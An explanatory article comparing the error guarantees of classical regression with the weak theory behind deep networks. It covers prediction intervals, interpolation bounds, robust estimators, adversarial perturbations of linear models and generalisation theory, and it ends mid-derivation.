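# Why deep networks fail in extreme ways while classical regression fails gracefully: the theory gap in deep learning

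## What does regression theory tell its users that deep learning theory does not?

Regression estimates a number from other numbers, while classification chooses one label from a fixed list. *Transgressing the boundaries* (Hartmann and Richter, 2023) illustrates regression with a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall in millimetres from past weather measurements, and classification with a program that identifies the class of object in an image from its pixels. Both start from training data, a set of inputs whose right answers are already known, and produce a function that returns answers for unlabelled inputs.

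Statisticians have fitted regression functions for more than two hundred years and have developed theory about how large the errors can get, under which assumptions, and when a user should stop trusting the answer. Deep learning, which fits very large functions called neural networks, has no comparable theory, though its results have been spectacular. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, point to 2012, when a network named AlexNet far outperformed its competitors in the ImageNet image recognition contest. They also recall that mathematicians agreed early on that nobody understood why the technology worked so well.

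A straight-line fit tends to go wrong gradually. A network can correctly name the animal in a photograph, then name a different animal with high confidence after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice. A method fails gracefully when its error grows gradually as the assumptions break down or the data become sparse, and its stated uncertainty reflects that error. An extreme failure is a large or highly confident error that follows a small change in the input, or that nothing in the model's output indicates.

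### Fitting a line and fitting a network

The computer scientist Boaz Barak recounts in *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics* that Gauss and Legendre independently invented least squares around 1800 to predict the orbits of asteroids and other celestial bodies. The method fits a line to a set of points (x, y) by minimizing the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the points and the line. The line has two adjustable numbers, a slope and an intercept, and a formula gives both exactly, with no searching. The slope is the sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) divided by the sum of (x − x̄)², where x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y. Here, "classical regression" means least squares and its smooth relatives with few inputs.

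A neural network is also a function with adjustable numbers, but it has far more of them. Its building block, the neuron, multiplies each input by a number (a weight), adds up the products and one further number (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. That function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1 turns the inputs (3, 4) into 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. For the inputs (1, 4), the sum is −3, so the output is 0. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. A network is deep when it has several layers between its input and its output.

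A classifier's last layer produces one score per class. The softmax formula then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax produces numbers of this form from any scores, so the formula alone doesn't justify the usual practice of reading the largest one as the network's confidence. Someone has to check separately whether the network is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, so that outputs of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

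Training adjusts a network's weights, which start out random, to reduce the average loss over all the training examples. The loss on one example measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. Gradient descent computes how steeply the average loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. For a straight line fitted with squared error, the loss is bowl-shaped, so small enough steps lead to the least-squares answer. A network's loss has a far more irregular shape, and Petersen and Zech note that gradient descent is not guaranteed in general to reach the lowest point, though where it stops is often good enough to be useful.

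Barak observes that fitting a regression and training a deep network look nearly identical in their mathematics and code, and that this likeness is misleading. He thinks training a large network is more like teaching a student a skill than estimating a curve. Even readers who doubt that comparison can accept that using the same procedure as regression does not give deep learning the same guarantees. Classical regression's guarantees come from specific assumptions about the data and from the simplicity of the fitted function.

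### The prediction interval of a straight line

Suppose somebody has fitted a line to n points and wants to predict y at a new position x₀. The height of the line at x₀ is the best guess. The 95% prediction interval, a range built to contain the new y 95% of the time, is

best guess ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)² / Sxx)

Here s measures the scatter of the points about the line. It is the square root of the mean squared gap, computed with n − 2 in place of n as the divisor. Sxx is the sum of the squared distances of the training x's from their average x̄. The multiplier t comes from a standard table for n − 2 degrees of freedom and is close to 2 unless n is small.

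Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, derives the expression by adding two sources of variation. The scatter of the new point contributes the 1 under the root. The error in the estimated line contributes the rest, because a line fitted to limited data may be a little too high or too low and may have slightly the wrong slope. An error in the slope has no effect at the centre of the data and a larger effect farther away, which is why the expression includes the squared distance.

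Suppose twenty training points lie at x = 1, 2, …, 20, and s = 1. Then x̄ is 10.5, Sxx is 665 and t is 2.101.

| New input x₀ | Value under the root | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5 (centre of the data) | 1.05 | 2.15 |
| 20 (last training point) | 1.19 | 2.29 |
| 40 | 2.36 | 3.23 |
| 100 | 13.10 | 7.60 |

The interval hardly changes within the range of the training data but widens outside it, eventually by about 0.08 for each further unit of x. The widening depends only on where the training inputs lie, so users can tell that x = 100 is a worse place to predict than x = 15 without collecting test data there.

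An example from Penn State uses real data to fit a line relating the skin cancer death rate in 49 US states to their latitude. At 40 degrees north, close to the average latitude of 39.5, the line predicts 150 deaths per 10 million people, with an interval from 111 to 189. At 28 degrees it predicts 222, with an interval from 181 to 263. The second interval is only slightly wider because most of the width comes from the scatter of individual places. The interval for the *average* rate at a given latitude leaves out this scatter, and it widens from 11 deaths at 40 degrees to almost 30 at 28 degrees. Minitab, the statistics program that produced the figures, also prints an X beside the row for 28 degrees to show that it is far from the latitudes in the data.

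These results depend on the conditions listed in the lesson: the true relation is a straight line, and the errors are independent, follow the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and have the same spread everywhere. The new x₀ must also lie within the range of the training data, a condition that the table's rows for 40 and 100 violate. *Prediction and Robustness*, another set of course notes, explains that this condition is needed because there is no evidence that the line continues outside the observed range. The half-width of 7.60 at x = 100 is correct if the relation stays straight that far, but it can be far too small if the relation bends, because the formula accounts for uncertainty about where the line lies but not about whether the relation is a line at all. Classical methods can fail badly for this reason, but a user who reads the conditions knows when that can happen.

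### The error bound for joining the dots

The other guarantee involves no probability. Suppose somebody knows the exact values of a function at a row of points and joins neighbouring points with straight segments. This is piecewise-linear interpolation. Between the points the segments will stray from the function, and the question is how far. Rutgers' *Math 574 Lecture Notes* state the answer for any function with a continuous second derivative, the quantity that measures how sharply a curve bends:

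largest error ≤ (h² / 8) × largest size of the second derivative

where h is the spacing of the points, or the widest gap if they are uneven. The course notes *Piecewise polynomial interpolation* reach this in two steps. At a position x between neighbours a and b, the error equals one half of (x − a)(x − b) times the second derivative at some place between a and b. The product (x − a)(x − b) is largest in size at the midpoint, where it comes to h²/4, and half of that is h²/8.

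The second derivative of the sine function never exceeds 1 in absolute value, so with points 0.1 apart the error is at most 0.01/8 = 0.00125. Halfway between 1.5 and 1.6, near the top of the wave, the actual error is 0.001249, so the bound is nearly exact there. Halving the spacing cuts the bound to a quarter.

A faster wave needs more points for the same error bound. The notes use sin(4πx) as an example. Its second derivative reaches about 158, so a spacing of 0.1 guarantees only that the error stays below 0.2. But a user can work this out beforehand and add points. The notes describe a procedure that estimates the bound on every segment and adds a point where the estimate is worst. On a test function with most of its movement near the middle, this procedure met its error tolerance with 33 points, while uniform refinement needed 81. However, users seldom know the second derivative, so the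 procedure has to estimate it from the same data, and the error bound is no longer strictly guaranteed.

### What makes the failure graceful

Three properties of these methods together make up graceful failure, and neither method has all of them in full.

Regression theory gives its users a bound on the error. For joined segments the bound is worst-case, meaning it covers every input in a stated set, here every x between the first point and the last. The prediction interval is weaker, since it allows one new point in twenty to fall outside. An average-case statement is weaker still and covers only typical inputs.

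Regression theory also tells its users how stable a model is, meaning how little its output changes when its input changes slightly. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the most a function's output can change per unit change of its input. For a straight line, it is the size of the slope. Penn State's mortality line falls by 5.98 deaths per 10 million for each degree of latitude, so a shift of a tenth of a degree changes the prediction by about 0.6 deaths per 10 million at any latitude. When straight segments join points on a function, the constant is the size of the steepest segment's slope, which can't exceed the steepest slope of the function itself.

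The remaining property is that the stated uncertainty grows with distance from the data. A straight-line fit has this property if its assumptions hold, but joined segments do not, because the bound does not apply beyond the outermost points and nothing replaces it there.

### What people know about a network, and what they cannot state

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that an experimenter can record every weight, every neuron's output, every gradient and every loss value throughout training. They attribute the difficulty of understanding networks to complexity, since the data, the network and the training rule can all be inspected but their interaction is very hard to analyse. Even the type of function is familiar. Petersen and Zech prove that ReLU networks are exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions, which consist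 of flat pieces joined at their edges, like dots joined by straight lines.

The h²/8 bound does not carry over to deep networks. It relies on segments that meet the true function at both ends, but in a network gradient descent determines where the edges of the pieces fall, and the true values there are generally unknown. The training examples are also far apart. A spacing of 0.1 takes 11 points for one input between 0 and 1, but for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels it would take 11 to the power of 784, a number with more than 800 digits. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality, and Petersen and Zech list among the field's questions why successful networks appear to avoid the problem. A classifier's target also jumps from one label to the next, so at the jump there is no second derivative to put into the formula.

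Users of deep networks rely on a test score instead of a bound. They run the trained network on labelled examples set aside for testing and count the mistakes. This is a good measure of generalisation, which is accuracy on new examples drawn from the same source as the training data. If a network gets 500 of 10,000 randomly drawn test images wrong, its true error rate lies between about 4.6% and 5.4%, with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires no theory of networks, but it applies only to the average error rate and not to any particular image. It also assumes, as Hartmann and Richter point out, that the source of the data stays the same after training. A difference between the training data and the data a model meets in use is called a distribution shift. If a hospital trains and tests a network on scans from one machine and then replaces that machine, the test score doesn't measure the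 network's accuracy on the new scans.

Guarantees of stability are weaker still. A ReLU network has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training does not limit how large that constant can be. The network can therefore be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and deliberately so that the model gets them wrong. Petersen and Zech define an adversarial example as an altered input that lies within a small distance δ of the original, that a person would give the same label, and that the classifier gets wrong even though it classifies the original correctly. In their illustration, adding almost imperceptible noise to an image of a panda makes the network label it a wombat, while a person still sees a panda.

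An ordinary test score does not measure this weakness, so researchers also report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every allowed small change. They cannot try every change, so they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Because an attack may miss a change that would have caused an error, this estimate can be too high but not too low.

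Softmax has no counterpart to regression's term (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx, which measures how far a new input lies from the training data. Hartmann and Richter write that deep learning in general has no reliable measure of how certain a prediction is, and they warn of overconfident predictions far from the training set. This is a serious problem for scientists who have to publish results with error bars. *Calibrated and uncertain* (2025) describes robust methods with a sound theoretical basis as perhaps the most pressing need of the natural sciences as their data and models grow.

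Classical generalisation theory bounds the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data, using the model's complexity and the number of training examples. For a network, complexity is roughly the number of parameters (weights and biases), and most networks in use are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training examples. Petersen and Zech state that the classical bounds do not hold for such networks. These networks often fit every training example exactly, including the noise (called interpolation), yet *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that they frequently do very well on new examples. According to *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025), there is little consensus on why. Even a better bound of the same type would leave much out, since *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that classical generalisation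 theory does not address distribution shift or adversarial robustness.

By a well-known theorem, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that this expressive power guarantees nothing about the error in practice. Fitting the training data exactly can also make a network unstable. If two training inputs lie 0.01 apart and their targets are 0 and 1, any function that fits both must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 100. Gottschling and colleagues prove a general form of this trade-off between accuracy and stability.

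They also sort the usual measures of error by whether a user can compute them from a single dataset. The Bayes risk, which is the error of the best possible predictor, generally cannot be computed this way. Measures of model complexity sometimes can, for restricted types of model. Gottschling and colleagues propose a quantity that can be computed from one dataset once the user has decided how to measure distance and how much noise to allow for. On a version of the dataset enlarged to allow for that noise, the smallest error any predictor could achieve is between half this quantity and the full quantity. A team could use it before training to judge whether its target is realistic. But the quantity is the same for every predictor, so it does not show which inputs a particular trained network will get wrong, or by how much.

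## Does classical regression always fail gracefully?

Classical regression can also fail badly. A polynomial can swing wildly between the points it was meant to join, and one mistyped number can flatten a fitted line. An extrapolated line can miss the truth by more than thirty times its stated margin of error, and a linear model with thousands of inputs is open to the same kind of attack as a deep network. Unlike the failures of deep networks, each of these has a known mathematical explanation and a remedy, though some of the remedies have drawbacks.

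### Polynomials through equally spaced points

One can also pass a single polynomial through all the points instead of joining them with straight segments. A polynomial of degree n is a sum of multiples of 1, x, x², and so on up to xⁿ, and exactly one polynomial of degree n or less passes through n + 1 points with different x values. Carl Runge discovered in 1901 that adding points can make the fit worse. His example was 1/(1 + 25x²), a smooth bump that reaches 1 at x = 0 and falls to about 0.04 at x = ±1.

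In *Exploring Runge's phenomenon*, a student project at the University of Luxembourg, Cosgun and Nies (2022) measured the largest error between −1 and 1. The table compares their results with the error of straight segments through the same equally spaced points.

| Points | Degree | Polynomial, equal spacing | Polynomial, Chebyshev points | Straight segments, equal spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
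| 11 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.11 | 0.067 |
| 21 | 20 | 59.8 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| 29 | 28 | 1,131 | 0.003 | 0.026 |

At degree 20, the polynomial matches the function at all 21 points, but its error between them reaches almost 60, even though the function never exceeds 1. The large errors occur near the two ends.

A formula for the error shows why. At a position x, the error equals the (n + 1)th derivative of the function at some place in the interval, divided by (n + 1)!, times the product of the distances from x to all the points. With equal spacing, this product is far larger near the ends. For 11 points, it is 67 times as large halfway across the outermost gap as halfway across a gap next to the centre, and for 21 points the ratio is about 35,000. Chebyshev points even this out because they are closer together near the ends. They lie directly below points spaced evenly along a semicircle drawn over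 the interval. With 11 points, the outermost gaps are 0.08 wide and the central ones 0.28.

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the error, but a very loose one. For 11 points the bound is above 300,000 with equal spacing and above 40,000 with Chebyshev points, so it can't explain why only the Chebyshev polynomials improve. A sharper bound is that the fitted polynomial's error is at most 1 + Λ times that of the best possible polynomial of the same degree, where Λ (the Lebesgue constant) depends only on where the points lie. For equally spaced points Λ grows exponentially with the degree, as *When do perturbed Chebyshev--Lobatto points remain Chebyshev?* (2026) notes, while for Chebyshev-type points it grows only logarithmically. The paper also proves that the polynomials still converge if the Chebyshev points are slightly out of place. On Runge's function the best polynomial's error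 shrinks by a factor of about 1.22 per degree, or about 7 over ten degrees, which matches the drop from 0.11 to 0.015 in the table.

Polynomial interpolation with clustered points and a stable algorithm is reliable only for reasonably smooth functions, although *The Runge Example for Interpolation and Wilkinson's Examples for Rootfinding* (2018) quotes the verdict that it is "bulletproof". Wein and Wojtowytsch (2026) cite Faber's theorem in *The double descent and Runge phenomena in overparametrized polynomial interpolation*. Under this theorem, no way of choosing the points in advance works for every continuous function, but Chebyshev points work for every function whose slope changes at a bounded rate.

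Someone whose sensors are already equally spaced can't move the points but can lower the polynomial's degree. Wein and Wojtowytsch point out that the problem disappears if the polynomial is fitted by least squares and its degree grows much more slowly than the number of points. The polynomial then no longer passes through every point.

### One bad data point

Least squares also has a weakness, because a change in one y value can move the slope by any amount. If the y value at position x changes by D, the slope changes by D(x − x̄)/Sxx, which grows without limit as D grows. For the same twenty points at x = 1, 2, …, 20, Sxx = 665, so adding 1,000 to the last y value raises the slope by 14.3. This failure is at least easy to detect, because the scatter s rises to more than 200 and the prediction interval becomes very wide.

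An error in x is more dangerous because it can be harder to detect. Suppose all twenty points lie exactly on the line y = x, but someone types the last x as 2,000 instead of 20. The fitted slope falls from 1 to 0.005. The bad point lies so far out that the line passes within 0.3 of it, so a search for large gaps between points and line would miss it. At x = 40, where the true value is 40, the 95% prediction interval runs from about −2 to 22. The point's leverage does reveal it. Leverage measures how strongly a point determines the line's height at its own position. It depends only on the x values and cannot exceed 1, and here it is 0.9999.

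Statisticians measure this kind of fragility with the breakdown point, which Donoho and Huber introduced for finite samples in 1983. It is the smallest fraction of the data that one must replace with arbitrary values to push an estimate beyond any limit. The mean of n numbers has a breakdown point of 1/n, since one bad value suffices, while the median's is about one half. *Least sum of squares of trimmed residuals regression* (2022) gives the corresponding values for regression, which for a straight line through 20 points come to:

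| Method | What it minimises | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Sum of squared gaps | 1/20 |
| Least absolute deviations | Sum of absolute gaps | 1/20 |
| Least trimmed squares | Sum of the smallest squared gaps, ignoring up to about half the points | 10/20 |

Like the median, least absolute deviations resists a wild y value, but it does no better than least squares against a wild x value. In the example with the mistyped 2,000, the correct line y = x has a total absolute gap of 1,980, all of it at the bad point, while a flat line at 10.5 has a total of 100. Least trimmed squares can leave the bad point out and recovers y = x exactly.

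Such protection usually makes a method less precise on clean data. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* (2015) describes S-estimators, which choose the line that minimises a robust measure of scatter. S-estimators can reach the highest possible breakdown point, but those that do are much less precise than least squares when the errors are normal. MM-estimators, which Yohai introduced in 1987, refine such a robust fit, keeping at least its breakdown point and recovering much of the lost precision. The paper sets its MM-estimator to 85% efficiency, so on clean normal data it needs about 18% more observations than least squares for the same precision. At that setting, the worst bias that contamination can cause is no larger than for the initial fit. *Multivariate MM-estimators with auxiliary Scale for Linear Models with Structured Covariance Matrices* (2025) extends these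 guarantees to models with several correlated outputs, proving breakdown points close to one half in large samples.

A high breakdown point guarantees only that an estimate stays within some limit, not that it is accurate. *Robust and sparse estimators for linear regression models* warns that a small fraction of bad data can still move the estimate a long way.

### A straight line fitted to a curve

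The prediction interval assumes that the true relation is a straight line. Suppose it is instead y = x²/100, with no noise. Fitting a line by least squares to the points at x = 1, 2, …, 20 gives y = 0.21x − 0.77. This line accounts for 94% of the variation in y, and s is only 0.31, so the fit looks good.

| x | True y | Line's prediction | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 3.43 | 2.72 to 4.14 |
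| 40 | 16 | 7.63 | 6.62 to 8.64 |
| 100 | 100 | 20.23 | 17.86 to 22.60 |

The interval widens away from the data, but much too slowly. At x = 100, the prediction is wrong by about 80, but the stated margin is 2.4. This is an extreme failure by the definition used here, because the error is large and nothing in the output indicates it.

A user could have caught it beforehand by plotting the gaps between the points and the line. The points lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle, a pattern that random noise would seldom produce. Adding x² as a second input fixes the model. But the check works only because the relation already bends within the data. If the relation were linear up to x = 20 and bent afterwards, no analysis of these twenty points could reveal the bend. The user could only avoid extrapolating or rely on outside knowledge of how the relation continues.

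### Ten thousand small coefficients

The examples so far have a single input. With many inputs, a linear model can fail in a way more familiar from image classifiers. Such a model multiplies each input xᵢ by a coefficient βᵢ and adds up the results. Suppose an adversary may shift every input by at most e, up or down. A shift of Δᵢ in input i changes the output by βᵢΔᵢ, which is at most e|βᵢ| in size. The total change is therefore at most

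e × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |βₘ|)

The adversary reaches this limit by raising each input that has a positive coefficient by the full e and lowering each input that has a negative one by the same amount. If this moves the output away from the right answer, the entire change in output adds to the existing error.

With 10,000 coefficients of 0.01 and e = 0.05, the worst shift moves the output by 0.05 × 100 = 5. If the direction of each shift is random, most of the changes cancel, and the typical change is e times the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The worst case is a hundred times the typical one, and for equal coefficients this ratio is always the square root of the number of inputs. Random testing would almost certainly miss the worst shift, because only one of the 2^10,000 sign patterns raises the output by the full 5. Goodfellow and colleagues applied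 the same argument to neural networks.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove in general that the worst squared error on an example is (|ordinary error| + e × size of β)², where the measure of size depends on how the attack is limited. The size of β is the sum of its absolute coefficients, here 100, if the limit applies to each input separately. It is the Euclidean length of β (the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients), here 1, if the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole shift. The same model therefore has a Lipschitz constant of 100 or 1, depending on how we measure changes in the input.

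They also show that a model can become more accurate and more fragile at the same time. Suppose the output y varies around 0 with standard deviation 1, and each of m inputs is a weak signal, y/√m, plus noise. The best predictor gives every input a coefficient of 1/√m. As m grows, its mean squared error, 1/m, approaches 0, while the sum of its coefficients, √m, grows without limit.

For m = 10,000, this is the model with coefficients of 0.01, and its typical error is 0.01. A shift of 0.05 would be too large for a fair test, since the noise in each input is only about 0.01, but shifting every input by even 0.001 moves the output by 0.1, ten times the typical error. No choice of coefficients avoids this without losing accuracy. Each input rises by only 0.01 when y rises by 1, so the coefficients of any linear model whose output rises by the same amount as y must add up to 100.

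How fast the fragility grows depends on the scale of the inputs. In this example, each input gets smaller as the number of inputs rises, so a fixed e becomes larger relative to them. Ribeiro and Schön find much slower growth, roughly with the square root of log m, in a related model where the typical size of the largest input stays constant. Their estimate depends partly on a conjecture that their experiments support.

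More inputs can also help. When there are more coefficients than training examples, many choices fit the data exactly, and a common rule is to take the one with the smallest Euclidean length (the minimum-norm solution). For independent inputs of equal variance, Ribeiro and Schön give its squared length as approximately

r² / (m/n) + σ² / (m/n − 1)

where n is the number of examples, r the length of the true coefficient vector and σ² the variance of the noise. With r and σ both equal to 1, this is about 10.9 when m is 1.1 times n, but only 0.21 when m is 10 times n. The larger model is therefore much more stable against attacks with limited Euclidean length. Against attacks that limit each input separately it gains no such protection, because the sum of absolute coefficients does not shrink in the same way.

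Noise in the training data can cause failure even in the favourable case. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that, under certain conditions on the data, minimum-norm fits can have near-optimal ordinary error while their error under attack explodes. It attributes this to fitting the noise. Results on nonparametric interpolation also address this problem.

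### Training a linear model against attacks

Adversarial training fits a model to the worst allowed version of each training example instead of the original. Those versions are hard to find for a network, but the formula above gives them for a linear model. Training a linear model this way therefore means minimising the average of (|error| + e × size of β)², a bowl-shaped function that standard software can minimise.

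This closely resembles regularisation, which adds a penalty for large coefficients to the training loss. Lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values, and ridge regression the sum of their squares. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten measurements each. Over a range of strengths for each method, training against separately limited shifts gave almost the same coefficients as lasso. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) had already noted that such training, like lasso, sets many coefficients to exactly zero.

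Adversarial training and ridge regression differ when there are more coefficients than examples. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues prove that, if the attack size e is below a threshold that can be computed from the data, adversarial training returns exactly the minimum-norm solution, meaning the smallest coefficients that fit the training data perfectly. A single training example with x = 1 and y = 1 shows why. Adversarial training minimises |1 − β| + e|β|, which gives β = 1, a perfect fit, when e is below 1 and jumps to β = 0 when e is above 1. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives β = 1/(1 + λ), which approaches a perfect fit only as λ goes to zero.

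Adversarial training has a practical advantage over lasso because users can set its maximum perturbation size, e, without knowing the noise level. The usual bound on lasso's error requires a penalty proportional to the noise level, which users seldom know. Ribeiro and colleagues prove a comparable bound for adversarial training without this requirement. On a dataset of wheat genomes, adversarial training with e set this way predicted a plant trait about as well as lasso with a carefully tuned penalty.

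### When classical methods fail gracefully

Regression fails gracefully because people usually apply it with few inputs, a smooth target, a model of the right form, and coefficients that regularisation or plentiful data keeps small. Meeting one of these conditions doesn't always make up for missing another. For instance, Wein and Wojtowytsch let the degree of a polynomial grow far beyond the number of data points and always chose the smallest coefficients in a basis of Chebyshev polynomials. This regularisation kept the fitted function's swings bounded, but the fit was inaccurate because the function approached zero almost everywhere between the data points.

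Most of these conditions are also easy to check. Leverage can be computed with one formula, and a plot shows any bend within the data. The sum of the absolute coefficients gives the exact worst case for a linear model under attack, while a deep network has no such simple formula. The exception is whether the model stays correct beyond the data, which classical theory can only state as an assumption.

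## Why does classical learning theory not explain deep networks?

Classical generalisation bounds are useful only if training chose the model from a small enough set of candidates. For deep networks this set is enormous, yet many of these networks do well on new data. Some researchers think this calls for a new theory of generalisation, while others think a suitable one has existed for decades and much of the field overlooked it.

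### Uniform convergence

Suppose somebody chooses a classifier before looking at any data and then counts its mistakes on n random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the share of mistakes falls more than t below the true error rate is at most e^(−2nt²). With 50,000 examples and t = 0.01, this is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

Training spoils this argument, because it chooses the classifier after seeing the examples and prefers classifiers that happen to do well on them. The classical remedy is uniform convergence, which requires the two error rates to be close for every candidate at once, including whichever one training picks. With |H| candidates, the chance that at least one of them looks better than it is by more than t is at most |H| times e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a small probability δ and solving for t shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

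true error ≤ training error + √((ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The added term grows with the number of candidates and shrinks as the sample grows. A computer typically stores each parameter in 32 bits, so there are at most 2^(32p) candidates for a model with p parameters. The table gives the added term for 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05.

| Parameters | Bits | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 | 0.022 |
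| 1,000 | 32,000 | 0.47 |
| 1,649,402 | 52.8 million | 19.1 |

The last row is for a real, fairly small image network. Its bound is the training error plus 1,910 percentage points. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, because no error rate exceeds 100%. Reducing the added term to 10 percentage points would take about 1.8 billion training images.

Counting versions may be too crude, since many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function. Theorists therefore also measure how well the candidates can fit arbitrary labels. The VC dimension is the largest number of examples that the candidates can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is how closely the best candidate can match random labels of +1 and −1 on average, and it reaches 1 if some candidate can always match them all. Either measure could in principle restore the guarantee if networks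 of this size could not fit arbitrary labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether they can. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a random one. Then they trained standard networks without changing any settings. The images no longer had anything to do with their labels, so one might expect training to stall or at least slow down a great deal. These are the accuracies, in percent, without any explicit regularisation:

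| Network | Parameters | True labels: training | True labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three plain layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One plain layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 100.0 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

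Inception memorised 50,000 random labels, and training took only slightly longer than usual. The networks also fitted images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.20% of the random labels, although nobody had tuned it for the task.

The same network, trained by the same rule on the same images, had a test error of about 14% with the true labels and 90% with random ones. A measure of richness that depends only on the set of candidates and the images is the same in both cases. Any bound on test error based on that measure must allow for 90%, so it cannot guarantee 14%. Zhang and colleagues apply similar reasoning to uniform stability, which also ignores the labels and measures how much replacing one training example can change the trained model.

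Regularisation is a poor explanation of why these networks generalise on real data. When Zhang and colleagues switched it off, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet it fell much further, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that is still far above the 0.1% that random guessing would score. Adding a penalty on large weights did stop AlexNet from fitting random labels, but the same penalty raised its test accuracy on true labels by only about one point.

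"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" also proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For the paper's 50,000 cropped CIFAR-10 training images, d is 2,352, so about 102,000 weights are enough, less than a tenth as many as the tested networks had.

When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had memorised the wrong labels while learning something from the right ones.

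### Counting only what training finds

The random-label experiment does not rule out uniform convergence as an explanation. Training never returns most of the functions that a network can represent, so a theorist could apply uniform convergence only to those it does return. Many later bounds take this approach and depend on the size of the trained weights, or their distance from their starting values, instead of the number of parameters.

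Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalization bounds based on uniform convergence can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and updated the weights after every example. As the number of training examples n grew, test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), while two leading bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data divided the error by about 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by at least about 4.8. The bounds scaled better with n when each update used a larger batch of examples.

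They then proved that in some cases no refinement along these lines can succeed. Their simplest case is a linear classifier that predicts one of two classes, +1 or −1, from the sign of its output. Each input has a short part that determines the class and a long part of D random numbers that carries no information. Training takes a single gradient step from zero, so one can write down what happens:

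- For a new input of class +1, the short part contributes 4 to the output. The long part contributes a random amount with mean 0 and, if D is 1,024 times the number of training examples, a standard deviation of about 1. The output is negative only about 3 times in 100,000.
- For a training input of class +1, the long part contributes about 32 more, because the learned weights include a copy of that very input. The output is about 36.
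- If somebody reverses the sign of the long part of that training input, it contributes −32 instead. The output is about −28, and the classifier gets it wrong.

The classifier therefore has almost no error on new data but 100% error on the sign-reversed copy of its training set. The random numbers are symmetric around zero, so the reversed set was as likely to occur as the original.

Uniform convergence fails here because it requires every classifier that training might return to have nearly the same error on almost any dataset as it has on average. A theorist may exclude a small fraction δ of the datasets, but must exclude the same ones for every classifier, and each classifier does badly on a different dataset. The tightest possible bound on the gap between the two errors is therefore close to 100%, even though every classifier in the set is nearly perfect.

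Nagarajan and Kolter found the same pattern in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.1. The network had one layer of 100,000 ReLU neurons, and its test error fell steadily as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. When they then moved every training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label, the network misclassified the whole set.

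These examples are constructed, and the proof covers only two-sided bounds, which also rule out a classifier looking *worse* on the data than it really is. Existing techniques produce two-sided bounds, but the argument would not apply to a one-sided bound. The proof also leaves open whether two-sided bounds could work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. Ordinary networks are only conjectured to behave in the same way, with a simple overall boundary and many microscopic irregularities around the training points.

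### Double descent and benign overfitting in linear regression

A model with no training error can still predict well, despite the long-standing textbook warning that it usually won't. Linear regression is the easiest place to see when this happens.

When a linear model has more coefficients than examples, gradient descent that starts from zero picks the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length. Zhang and colleagues give the reason: every step adds multiples of the training inputs to the coefficients, so the result is always a combination of training inputs. If X is the table of inputs with one row per example, and the rows are independent, the only such combination that fits every target in the list y is

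β = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

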